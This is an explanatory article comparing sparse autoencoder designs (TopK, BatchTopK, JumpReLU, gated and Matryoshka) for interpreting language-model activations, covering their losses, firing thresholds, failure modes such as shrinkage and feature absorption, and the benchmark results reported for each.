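# Benchmark comparisons of TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, gated and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

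## What a sparse autoencoder does and how two are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal state using a few parts from a large dictionary, in the hope that a person can name each part. Researchers have proposed several designs since 2023. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs under matched conditions and scored them on eight metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside a large one, came first on five of the eight at the sparsity levels people normally use, though they reproduced the model's state a little less accurately than the closest competing designs. No design was best on every metric, and making the dictionary larger or sparser improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

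### Activations, features and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this vector has 768 entries. Interpreting the activation one neuron at a time mostly fails. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a single neuron in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

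The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). A feature here means a property that researchers take the model to represent, such as "this text is in French". A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Measuring one feature along its direction then also picks up part of the features that overlap with it, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls interference. Superposition can still work if only a few features are present on any one token. If each activation is a sum of a few directions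 from a large fixed set, a network trained to find such sums has some chance of recovering the set.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer, and later designs modify that baseline. By Anthropic's count, the autoencoder extracted more than 4,000 interpretable units from the layer's 512 neurons.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f(x)$, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

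$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces a score for the input, and the ReLU function replaces any negative score with zero. The result for row $i$, $f_i(x)$, is the activation value of latent $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder direction. The output is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each scaled by its latent's activation value, plus a constant. A latent is a unit of the SAE that may or may not capture a feature of the language model. Older papers use "feature" for both, which causes confusion.

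Width and L0 measure an SAE's size and sparsity. Width is the number of latents in the dictionary, which is about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 for the SAEs in SAEBench. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. An SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 40 uses, on average, about 0.24% of its latents for each token.

### The ReLU baseline and shrinkage

Training has to reward accuracy and sparsity together. The baseline ReLU SAE does so with a loss of two terms:

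$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activation values, since none of them is negative. Ideally the penalty would count active latents, but a count does not change smoothly and so provides no useful gradient for training, so the L1 sum is used instead. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error, and a higher $\lambda$ generally gives a lower L0. Without a further constraint, training could cut the penalty and leave the output unchanged by making every activation value tiny and every decoder direction long. To prevent this, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) follows Bricken and colleagues in fixing every decoder direction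 at length one.

The stand-in has a cost, because the L1 penalty charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence. Take an SAE with a single latent whose direction is already correct, and a feature present with strength $g$. Training minimises $(g - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f = g - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the SAE outputs one half where it could have output exactly 1, an error called shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* that the amount lost is the same whatever the feature's strength. A strong feature therefore loses a small fraction of its value, and a feature weaker than the threshold disappears.

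Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this effect in real SAEs. The baseline's reconstructions were systematically too small, and the bias grew with $\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ also controls L0, the baseline is most distorted where it is sparsest. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested for shrinkage by freezing the choice of active latents and the decoder, then re-optimising only the activation values. In ReLU SAEs the values rose on average, as expected if the L1 penalty had been holding them down. In TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, they did not. Re-optimising closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so shrinkage cannot fully explain the baseline's worse performance. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs address shrinkage in other ways.

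### Dead, split, absorbed and composed

A dead latent is one that never fires, so an SAE's nominal width can far exceed the number of latents it actually uses. In practice, Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They cite an earlier SAE of 34 million latents of which only 12 million were alive, and in their own trials up to 90% died when they took no precautions. They reduced the share to 7% in an SAE of 16 million latents by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

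Dead latents are an unintended result of training, and they raise the loss. Splitting, absorption and composition are harder to deal with because each can lower the loss.

Feature splitting happens when a general feature breaks up into several narrower latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a small SAE with one latent for punctuation marks, where a larger SAE may have separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. An SAE with both a punctuation latent and a comma latent must activate both to represent a comma as punctuation. If the comma latent's direction already includes the punctuation direction, the comma latent alone is enough. When an SAE is wide enough to give every mark its own latent, the general latent becomes redundant and can disappear. How much this matters depends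 on how the SAE is used. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lower-case l. They regard such a pair as harmless, since both latents are easy to find and label. Bussmann and colleagues are more concerned about splitting, because the language model may itself use the general concept even though the SAE no longer has a latent for it.

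Feature absorption is a partial and more misleading version of this problem. The general latent survives but fails to fire on some cases that a more specific latent has taken over. In Bussmann and colleagues' example, one latent fires on female names until a second specialises in "Lily", after which the first fires on all female names except Lily. A researcher who looks at the first latent's typical activations will see Mary, Jane and Sarah and label it "female names", missing the exception.

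The arithmetic behind this is short. Let the two features have directions $p$ (female name) and $c$ (Lily), at right angles and of length one, so that the activation for "Lily" is $p + c$. In the tidy solution the two latents each fire with value 1, for an L0 of 2 and an L1 cost of 2. Now let the Lily latent's decoder direction tilt towards $p$, and let the female-name latent's encoder subtract a fraction $\delta$ of the $c$ direction. On "Mary" nothing changes. On "Lily" the general latent's value falls to $1 - \delta$ and the Lily latent makes up the difference, so the reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. The expected L1 cost, with decoder directions kept at length one, is

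$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability of the general one alone. The bracket falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent is silent on "Lily". Chanin and colleagues first proved the result in a simpler form that lets the specific latent's direction grow longer, and Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, derived the square-root version.

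Jin and colleagues also extended the argument to TopK SAEs, which matters more for comparing designs. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but it can use only a fixed number of latents per token. Absorption frees one of those latents, which the SAE can use to reduce error elsewhere. Fixing shrinkage therefore doesn't remove the incentive to absorb. Both proofs consider two latents in isolation, and they show that the loss favors absorption but not how much absorption training will produce. Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in a toy setting, using an SAE with four latents trained on four artificial features. Each latent matched one feature perfectly when the features occurred independently, but absorption appeared when they changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside another.

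Feature composition merges features that have no such hierarchy. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can cover these with six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can give each of the nine combinations its own latent, so that only one fires. The larger SAE looks sparser, but it no longer has a latent for "blue". It also needs more latents, and the gap grows quickly. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would need 100 latents instead of 20. Leask and colleagues found signs of composition in SAEs trained on GPT-2, where they could break down a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

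### Matching L0 and width

The first thing anyone measures about an SAE is reconstruction, either directly, as squared error or the share of variance explained, or through its effect on the language model. For the second method researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's output, let the model carry on predicting text, and compute

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}}$$

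Here $CE$ is the model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, and "zero" means replacing the activations with zeros. A perfect SAE scores 100%. The scale makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the activations does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but with it in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

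On any measure, a single score is weak evidence that a design is better, because letting more latents fire or widening the dictionary can also improve the score. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as L0, the number of active latents, approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. A wider dictionary makes a close match easier to find, and they call a comparison of errors across different widths "not a fair comparison". They fitted a formula for the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and 32 active, it predicts that going to 65,536 latents would cut the error by about 12%, while doubling the active latents instead would cut it by about 8%. If a new design beat an old one by 10% while using a larger dictionary, the dictionary alone might explain the gain.

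Researchers hold width fixed, train each design at several sparsity levels, and plot reconstruction against L0. Curves are also the only practical way to compare most designs at the same L0. TopK lets the researcher set L0 exactly, but with a sparsity penalty L0 depends on the choice of $\lambda$, so researchers have to interpolate between the points. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six L0 values from 20 to 640 at each width and gave every SAE the same data in the same order. Curves also show where an advantage holds, since a design may be better at an L0 of 40 but not at 300. If one curve is better at every L0, that design is a Pareto improvement. The horizontal gap between the curves is the difference in how many active latents the designs need for the same reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, at many of the places they tested, gated SAEs needed half as many active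 latents as the baseline to recover the same loss.

Deciding what counts as an equal comparison still takes judgement. Gated SAEs take up to 1.5 times as much computation to train, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the baseline 50% more latents to match. L0 is also a crude measure, because it counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one. Baseline SAEs tend to have many weak activations, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning them might close some of the gap with gated SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and then removing its smaller activations sometimes worked better than training with a strong penalty.

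Even a perfectly matched curve measures only how economically an SAE describes activations. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a limiting case, repeated by Karvonen and colleagues, of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. Such an SAE could have a separate latent for every activation vector the model can produce, so it would reconstruct each vector perfectly using one latent. No SAE could do better on sparsity or reconstruction. But it would be a lookup table in which "blue square" and "blue circle" share no latents, so a researcher would learn nothing from it about how the model organises what it represents.

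## How TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated autoencoders decide which latents fire

The encoder gives each latent $i$ a score $z_i$, called the pre-activation, which is a projection of the activation plus a constant bias. In the baseline SAE, a latent fires whenever this score is positive. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs keep this linear scoring and the decoder but change the rule for firing. In effect, each sets a threshold above zero and passes scores above it through at full size.

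The L1 penalty's shrinkage is one reason to want such a threshold, but ReLU would have a problem even without the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate it in their paper on gated SAEs with a feature that is present half the time. When the feature is present, its score averages about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is absent, overlapping features still affect the score, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A ReLU that starts at 0 fires on half the tokens where the feature is absent. Lowering the bias so that the ReLU starts at 1 cuts this to about 16%. But a ReLU outputs the distance from its starting point, so a score of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the output would correct that value but distort others, turning 1.5 into 1 and 2.5 into 3. A rule with a separate threshold can output 0 for every score below 1 and still output 2 as 2.

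An example with two tokens and four latents shows how the rules differ. Suppose the encoder gives token A the scores 3.0, 2.0, 0.9 and 0.2 and token B the scores 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, and the researcher wants an average L0 of 2. Plain ReLU keeps all eight values, for an L0 of 4. Lowering every bias by 0.5 would leave four values, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.4 on A and 0.7 on B. That meets the L0 target, but makes every remaining value 0.5 too low.

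### TopK

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

Here $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset that the decoder adds back. With $k = 2$, latents 1 and 2 fire on both tokens. Their values are 3.0 and 2.0 on token A, and 1.2 and 0.4 on token B.

Because the TopK rule itself enforces sparsity, the main loss is just the squared reconstruction error. *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, a 2026 paper on how language models reason, uses TopK to avoid shrinkage.

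The weakness of the rule in training is that a latent outside the top $k$ outputs zero and so gets no gradient from the main loss. A latent that falls behind on every token has no way to catch up. The term that Gao and colleagues add to the loss to revive dead latents, called AuxK, counters this. With it, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

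where $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the remaining error, $\hat{e}$ is its reconstruction from dead latents alone, typically the 512 with the highest scores, and $\alpha$ is small, typically 1/32. The extra term adds about 10% to the cost of training.

Training with a fixed $k$ also makes the SAE somewhat dependent on that value. When Gao and colleagues changed $k$ after training, the error kept falling for values slightly above the original, then rose substantially. Adding a second reconstruction loss at $4k$, with a weight of one eighth, fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at $k$ itself. Every token must still use exactly $k$ latents, however much information it carries. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this more basic limitation and would have preferred to constrain only the average.

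### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda made that change in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK pools all the scores and keeps the $n \times k$ largest. In the example, $n$ and $k$ are both 2, so it keeps four of the eight scores: 3.0, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.9. Latents 1, 2 and 3 fire on A and only latent 1 fires on B, so L0 still averages 2.

If the decoder directions are at right angles and each score equals the true strength of its feature, dropping a score adds its square to the reconstruction error. TopK drops 0.9 and 0.2 on A and 0.3 and 0.05 on B, for a total error of 0.94. BatchTopK drops 0.2 on A and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 on B, for a total of 0.29. The ReLU with lowered biases keeps the same four latents as BatchTopK, but each kept value is off by 0.5, so its total is 1.29.

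*Priors in Time* (2025), which examines the statistical assumptions built into different SAEs, describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK using Lagrange multipliers. Here, a multiplier is the amount by which one more active latent must reduce the error to be worth using. TopK implies a separate multiplier for every token. On token B it is low enough that a latent with a score of 0.4 fires, while on token A it is high enough to exclude one with a score of 0.9. BatchTopK implies one multiplier for the whole batch, so latents go to the tokens where they reduce the error most.

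BatchTopK uses the same auxiliary loss against dead latents as TopK. After training, though, the pooling becomes a nuisance, because the latents active on a token would depend on which other tokens happened to share its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with a single threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest surviving value over a number of batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\min\{f_{ij}(X) : f_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

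Here $X$ is a batch and $f_{ij}$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$. For the two-token batch above, the smallest surviving value is 0.9. From then on, a latent fires on any token where its score reaches $\theta$, so L0 is close to $k$ on average but can vary from text to text. This two-stage procedure is now common. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives it as the standard definition of the design. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies latents that stay active over several tokens, uses it for all its SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench also use the BatchTopK rule.

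### JumpReLU

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent a threshold of its own and let training find it:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the thresholds for the four latents are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Latents 1, 2 and 4 then fire on A, and only latent 1 fires on B. L0 again averages 2, but no shared threshold could produce this selection, because a score of 0.2 is kept while a score of 0.9 is dropped.

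The error count used above, which assumed every score was genuine, makes this look like a bad choice, with a total of 1.06. But if overlapping features regularly push latent 3's score up to 0.9 when its own feature is absent, and latent 4's score stays near zero unless its feature is present, then latent 3's 0.9 is noise and latent 4's 0.2 is signal. Separate thresholds can account for this difference.

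The loss penalises the number of active latents itself, where the baseline penalises their sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

On a single token this count has no useful gradient, which is why the baseline uses the L1 sum. Averaged over all tokens, however, the loss does change as a threshold moves, because a few tokens have scores right at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of this average:

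$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often the latent's score falls at the threshold. Raising the threshold switches the latent off on those borderline tokens. The first term in the bracket is the reconstruction error this adds, and $\lambda$ is the penalty it removes. Training raises the threshold when $\lambda$ is larger than the added error and lowers it when $\lambda$ is smaller.

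If the directions are orthogonal and the scores are noise-free, the first term equals $\theta_i^2$, because dropping a value of $\theta_i$ adds its square to the error. Training then settles where $\theta_i^2 = \lambda$, so every latent has the same threshold, $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The thresholds differ when some latents have noisier scores than others. If a latent's borderline scores often come from interference, dropping them adds little error, and its threshold rises.

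The training code estimates this gradient from a batch using a straight-through estimator, which substitutes a gradient for a step where the true one is zero or undefined. Only tokens whose scores lie within a narrow window around the threshold contribute to the estimate. Narrowing the window makes the estimate noisier because fewer tokens fall inside it, but widening it adds bias. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on a width of 0.001, for activations scaled to a mean squared length of one, and found that the window's shape hardly mattered.

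The penalty adjusts only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights are trained only to minimise reconstruction error, so the penalty doesn't shrink the values of the latents that fire. The design also needs no auxiliary loss, and few of its latents died in the experiments.

Bussmann and colleagues see a major disadvantage compared with TopK and BatchTopK in having to train several SAEs with different penalties to hit a chosen L0. But *Jumping Ahead* already contained a remedy, which was to replace the penalty with

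$$\lambda \left( \frac{\lVert f(x) \rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2$$

SAEs trained this way on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B ended close to their target L0 and reconstructed about as well as the ordinary version. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a controller that adjusts $\lambda$ during training to reach a target L0, including for baseline SAEs. The TopK family has direct control of L0 built in, but other designs can add it with some extra code.

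### Gated SAEs and P-annealing

Gated SAEs came before the other three designs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues started from the observation that the baseline encoder does two jobs, detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are, and that only detection needs a sparsity penalty. They gave each job its own path:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

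The left-hand factor is the gate, which is 1 for latents that may fire and 0 for the rest. The right-hand factor supplies the values, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The two paths share their directions to avoid doubling the size of the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ times a learned positive number, so the gated SAE has only two more parameters per latent than the baseline.

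The gate is a step function, so no gradient flows back through it. The solution this time was a loss with three terms, in which $g(x)$ stands for the positive part of the gate's scores:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert g(x) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(g(x)) \rVert_2^2$$

The L1 penalty now applies only to the gate's scores, not to the output values. By itself it would close every gate, so the third term requires the gate's scores to reconstruct the activation too, which rewards opening a gate when its feature is present. The L1 penalty shrinks those scores, and a decoder trained on them would adapt to the shrunken values. The third term therefore uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which passes no gradient back to the real one. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze it, performance fell. Giving the two paths entirely separate weights made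 the encoder more flexible but the results slightly worse. Gated SAEs take more compute to train because the decoder runs twice. As in the baseline, L0 depends on $\lambda$.

P-annealing keeps the ReLU encoder and changes the penalty. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, replace the sum of the activation values with the sum of $f_i^{\,p}$, and lower $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. At $p = 1$, the penalty on a value of 3.0 is fifteen times the penalty on a value of 0.2. At $p = 0.2$ it is only 1.7 times as large, so the sum is close to a count of the active latents. Training that started at a low $p$ tended to get stuck in poor solutions. The method adjusts the coefficient $\lambda$ during training to keep the penalty's overall strength steady. On language models trained on chess and Othello games, SAEs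 trained this way performed about as well as gated SAEs, which take more computation.

### The rules as thresholds

These designs are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. Take the gated encoder first, and consider one latent, leaving out the offset. Let $u$ be the projection of the activation onto the shared direction and $\rho$ the positive number that links the two paths. The gate opens when $u + b_{\text{gate}} > 0$, and the magnitude path computes $z = \rho u + b_{\text{mag}}$. Solving the second equation for $u$ and substituting it into the first, the gate opens exactly when

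$$z > b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\, b_{\text{gate}}$$

The right-hand side is constant for each latent, so a gated encoder with shared weights is a JumpReLU encoder with threshold $\theta = b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\, b_{\text{gate}}$, as long as $\theta$ is positive.

After training, BatchTopK is also a JumpReLU SAE, with one threshold for all latents. In the example, any threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 reproduces its selection. Gao and colleagues point out that without an encoder bias, TopK is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold adjusts for each token so that exactly $k$ latents fire. That threshold lies between 0.9 and 2.0 for token A and between 0.3 and 0.4 for token B.

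| Design | Threshold | Added to the squared error | What sets L0 | Fire on A | Fire on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Zero | L1 penalty on values | $\lambda$ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| TopK | Differs by token | Dead-latent loss | $k$, exactly | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| BatchTopK | One for all latents and tokens after training | Dead-latent loss | $k$, on average | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| JumpReLU | Differs by latent | L0 penalty | $\lambda$, or a target L0 | 1, 2, 4 | 1 |
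| Gated, shared weights | Differs by latent | L1 penalty on gate scores, second reconstruction | $\lambda$ | 1, 2, 4 with the same thresholds | 1 with the same thresholds |

Two SAEs with the same form of encoder can learn different dictionaries, because the loss shapes the directions as well as the thresholds. For example, gated and JumpReLU SAEs have the same form of encoder, but in the experiments of *Jumping Ahead* the JumpReLU loss produced better reconstructions than the gated loss at the same L0. Researchers also can't freely swap one rule for another after training. Gao and colleagues replaced TopK with a fixed threshold in trained SAEs and found that the threshold did as well as TopK when L0 was below the trained $k$, but worse when L0 was above it.

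### What the original papers reported

All four papers appeared in 2024, and each compared its own design with earlier ones. They are best read as a history of improvements in reconstruction.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues made the largest claim, for gated SAEs. They tested three models, a one-layer transformer, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B, at several layers and sites. In one pair of SAEs from layer 20 of Gemma-7B, the baseline recovered 97.15% of the loss with an average of 27.8 active latents, while the gated SAE recovered 97.14% with 12.3, even though the baseline had 50% more latents in total. The gated SAE also had almost no shrinkage. The best single rescaling factor for its outputs was almost exactly 1, whereas the baseline's outputs were about 12% too small.

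Most of the gated SAE's gain came from better encoder and decoder directions rather than from curing shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on the one-layer model by freezing a baseline SAE's directions and learning only a new scale and shift for each latent. This also cured shrinkage, but it closed only a small part of the gap to the gated SAE. Gao and colleagues got a consistent result from a similar test on TopK.

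Gao and colleagues reported that TopK SAEs had lower reconstruction error than ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small at the same L0, and that the gap grew as the dictionary widened. The comparison with gated SAEs depended on the measure. The two had comparable squared error with 32,768 latents, while TopK with 131,072 latents degraded the language model's predictions less than any other design they tried, including gated SAEs. Runs on GPT-4 gave similar results, though Gao and colleagues were less confident in their baselines there.

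*Jumping Ahead* compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs of about 131,000 latents at three layers and three sites per layer, each trained on 8 billion tokens. It measured the raw increase in the language model's loss with the SAE in place. JumpReLU SAEs did consistently better than gated ones. They were at least as good as TopK SAEs and often slightly better, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues called "a mild improvement". The researchers also valued JumpReLU's more efficient training, which requires neither a search for the largest scores nor a second pass through the decoder.

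JumpReLU's lead over gated SAEs may come partly from latents that fire on over 10% of tokens, which tend to be hard to interpret. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more of these latents than gated SAEs did. They made up under 0.06% of the dictionary, or roughly 80 latents, but they are active so often that they could contribute a good deal to reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that a loss designed to suppress them might bring JumpReLU's results closer to those of gated SAEs.

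Bussmann and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B for a billion tokens each, with $k$ set to 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models and degraded the models' predictions less. It activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text. This marker carries almost no information, but TopK would still activate $k$ latents on it. BatchTopK also did better than JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed better than JumpReLU at every $k$ but preserved the model's predictions better only at $k = 16$.

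The papers contain much less about whether people could interpret the latents. In the gated study, raters judged whether 342 latents were interpretable, answering "no", "maybe" or "yes" without knowing which design each came from. With those answers scored as 0, 1 and 2, gated latents scored 0.13 points higher than the baseline (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.060). Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded only that the two designs were comparably interpretable.

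In the JumpReLU study, five raters assessed 405 latents from gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and gave all three designs similar marks. The 135 ratings per design were too few to detect a gap of less than about ten percentage points. The SAEs were also only loosely matched in sparsity. They were those closest to an L0 of 20, 75 or 150, and Bussmann and colleagues object that their L0 still differed significantly. An automated test covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, a Google model, wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than gated ones, but scores varied widely within each design, and the comparison pooled SAEs of very different sparsity.

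One automated measure found a clear difference between TopK and ReLU SAEs. Gao and colleagues described latents by simple token patterns and checked how well the patterns predicted when each latent fired. The patterns caught over 1.5 times as large a share of the actual firings for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs of the same width and similar L0, with slightly more false predictions. This is consistent with the threshold removing weak, spurious activations. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability. They assumed that BatchTopK latents would be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar.

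The reconstruction results show that each of the newer designs beats the ReLU baseline, since the gains were large and appeared on several models. The order among the newer designs is less certain, because each team trained the competing designs itself, with its own settings, and the gaps were small enough for those settings to matter. By 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso were describing BatchTopK and JumpReLU as nearly equivalent. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues adapted their training algorithms from a single open-source library, which removes one source of difference between the designs.

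## How Matryoshka training nests small dictionaries inside large ones

The losses for TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs all measure reconstruction with the dictionary as a whole, so they do not penalise absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, also require the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the later ones.

The idea comes from a 2022 method for training embeddings whose first entries also work as a shorter embedding. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024) and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) independently applied it to SAEs, about a week apart and under the same name. Nabeshima and Bussmann then jointly led Bussmann et al. (2025).

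### The nested loss

Number the latents in order. A prefix is the first $m$ of them, and its reconstruction uses only those latents:

$$\hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

As before, $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The loss adds up the errors of several prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

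Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix sizes, which always includes the full width, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss that TopK training uses to reduce the number of dead latents. All prefixes share one encoder and one decoder.

For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents affect all five reconstruction errors, while the last 34,816 affect only one. Because the smallest prefix has so few latents, each has to be useful on a lot of text, which favors general concepts. Later latents can represent more specific ones.

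These prefixes are fixed before training. Nabeshima instead used ten prefixes for each batch. One was always the full dictionary, and the lengths of the other nine were drawn at random from a truncated Pareto distribution, which makes short prefixes more common than long ones. Random lengths avoid hard boundaries between groups of latents. Bussmann and colleagues compared the two methods at a width of 16k. Random prefixes did about as well as fixed ones on most metrics and slightly worse on two tests of how well latents capture and separate concepts. They chose fixed prefixes for their main experiments.

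Nesting takes less computation than five separate passes would, because the encoder runs only once. The training code adds each group's contribution to a running total and records the error after each addition. Training still took about 50% longer with five prefixes, and Nabeshima reported the same increase with ten. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) describes a third version, developed independently, that used three prefixes and faster code for sparse decoding. Its training steps took about 25% longer. Separate SAEs at the five Gemma widths would have 118,784 latents in total, so encoding with all five would take about 1.8 times as much computation as encoding with the largest alone.

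### A controlled test of nesting

The nested loss can be used with any firing rule. Nabeshima used ReLU with a sparsity penalty, and Peter and Søgaard used TopK. Gemma Scope 2, a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, combines the loss with JumpReLU, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). "Matryoshka" therefore refers to a training method, and a Matryoshka SAE's results also depend on its firing rule.

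In SAEBench's Matryoshka SAEs, BatchTopK selects latents from the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses the selected latents that fall within it. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the full width, the loss is the ordinary BatchTopK loss. Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on the same data as the SAEBench baselines, in the same order and with the same settings. Comparing Matryoshka with BatchTopK therefore isolates the effect of nesting, except that the Matryoshka SAEs took longer to train and the researchers did not adjust the baseline to compensate. A comparison with a ReLU or gated SAE also includes the effect of a different firing rule.

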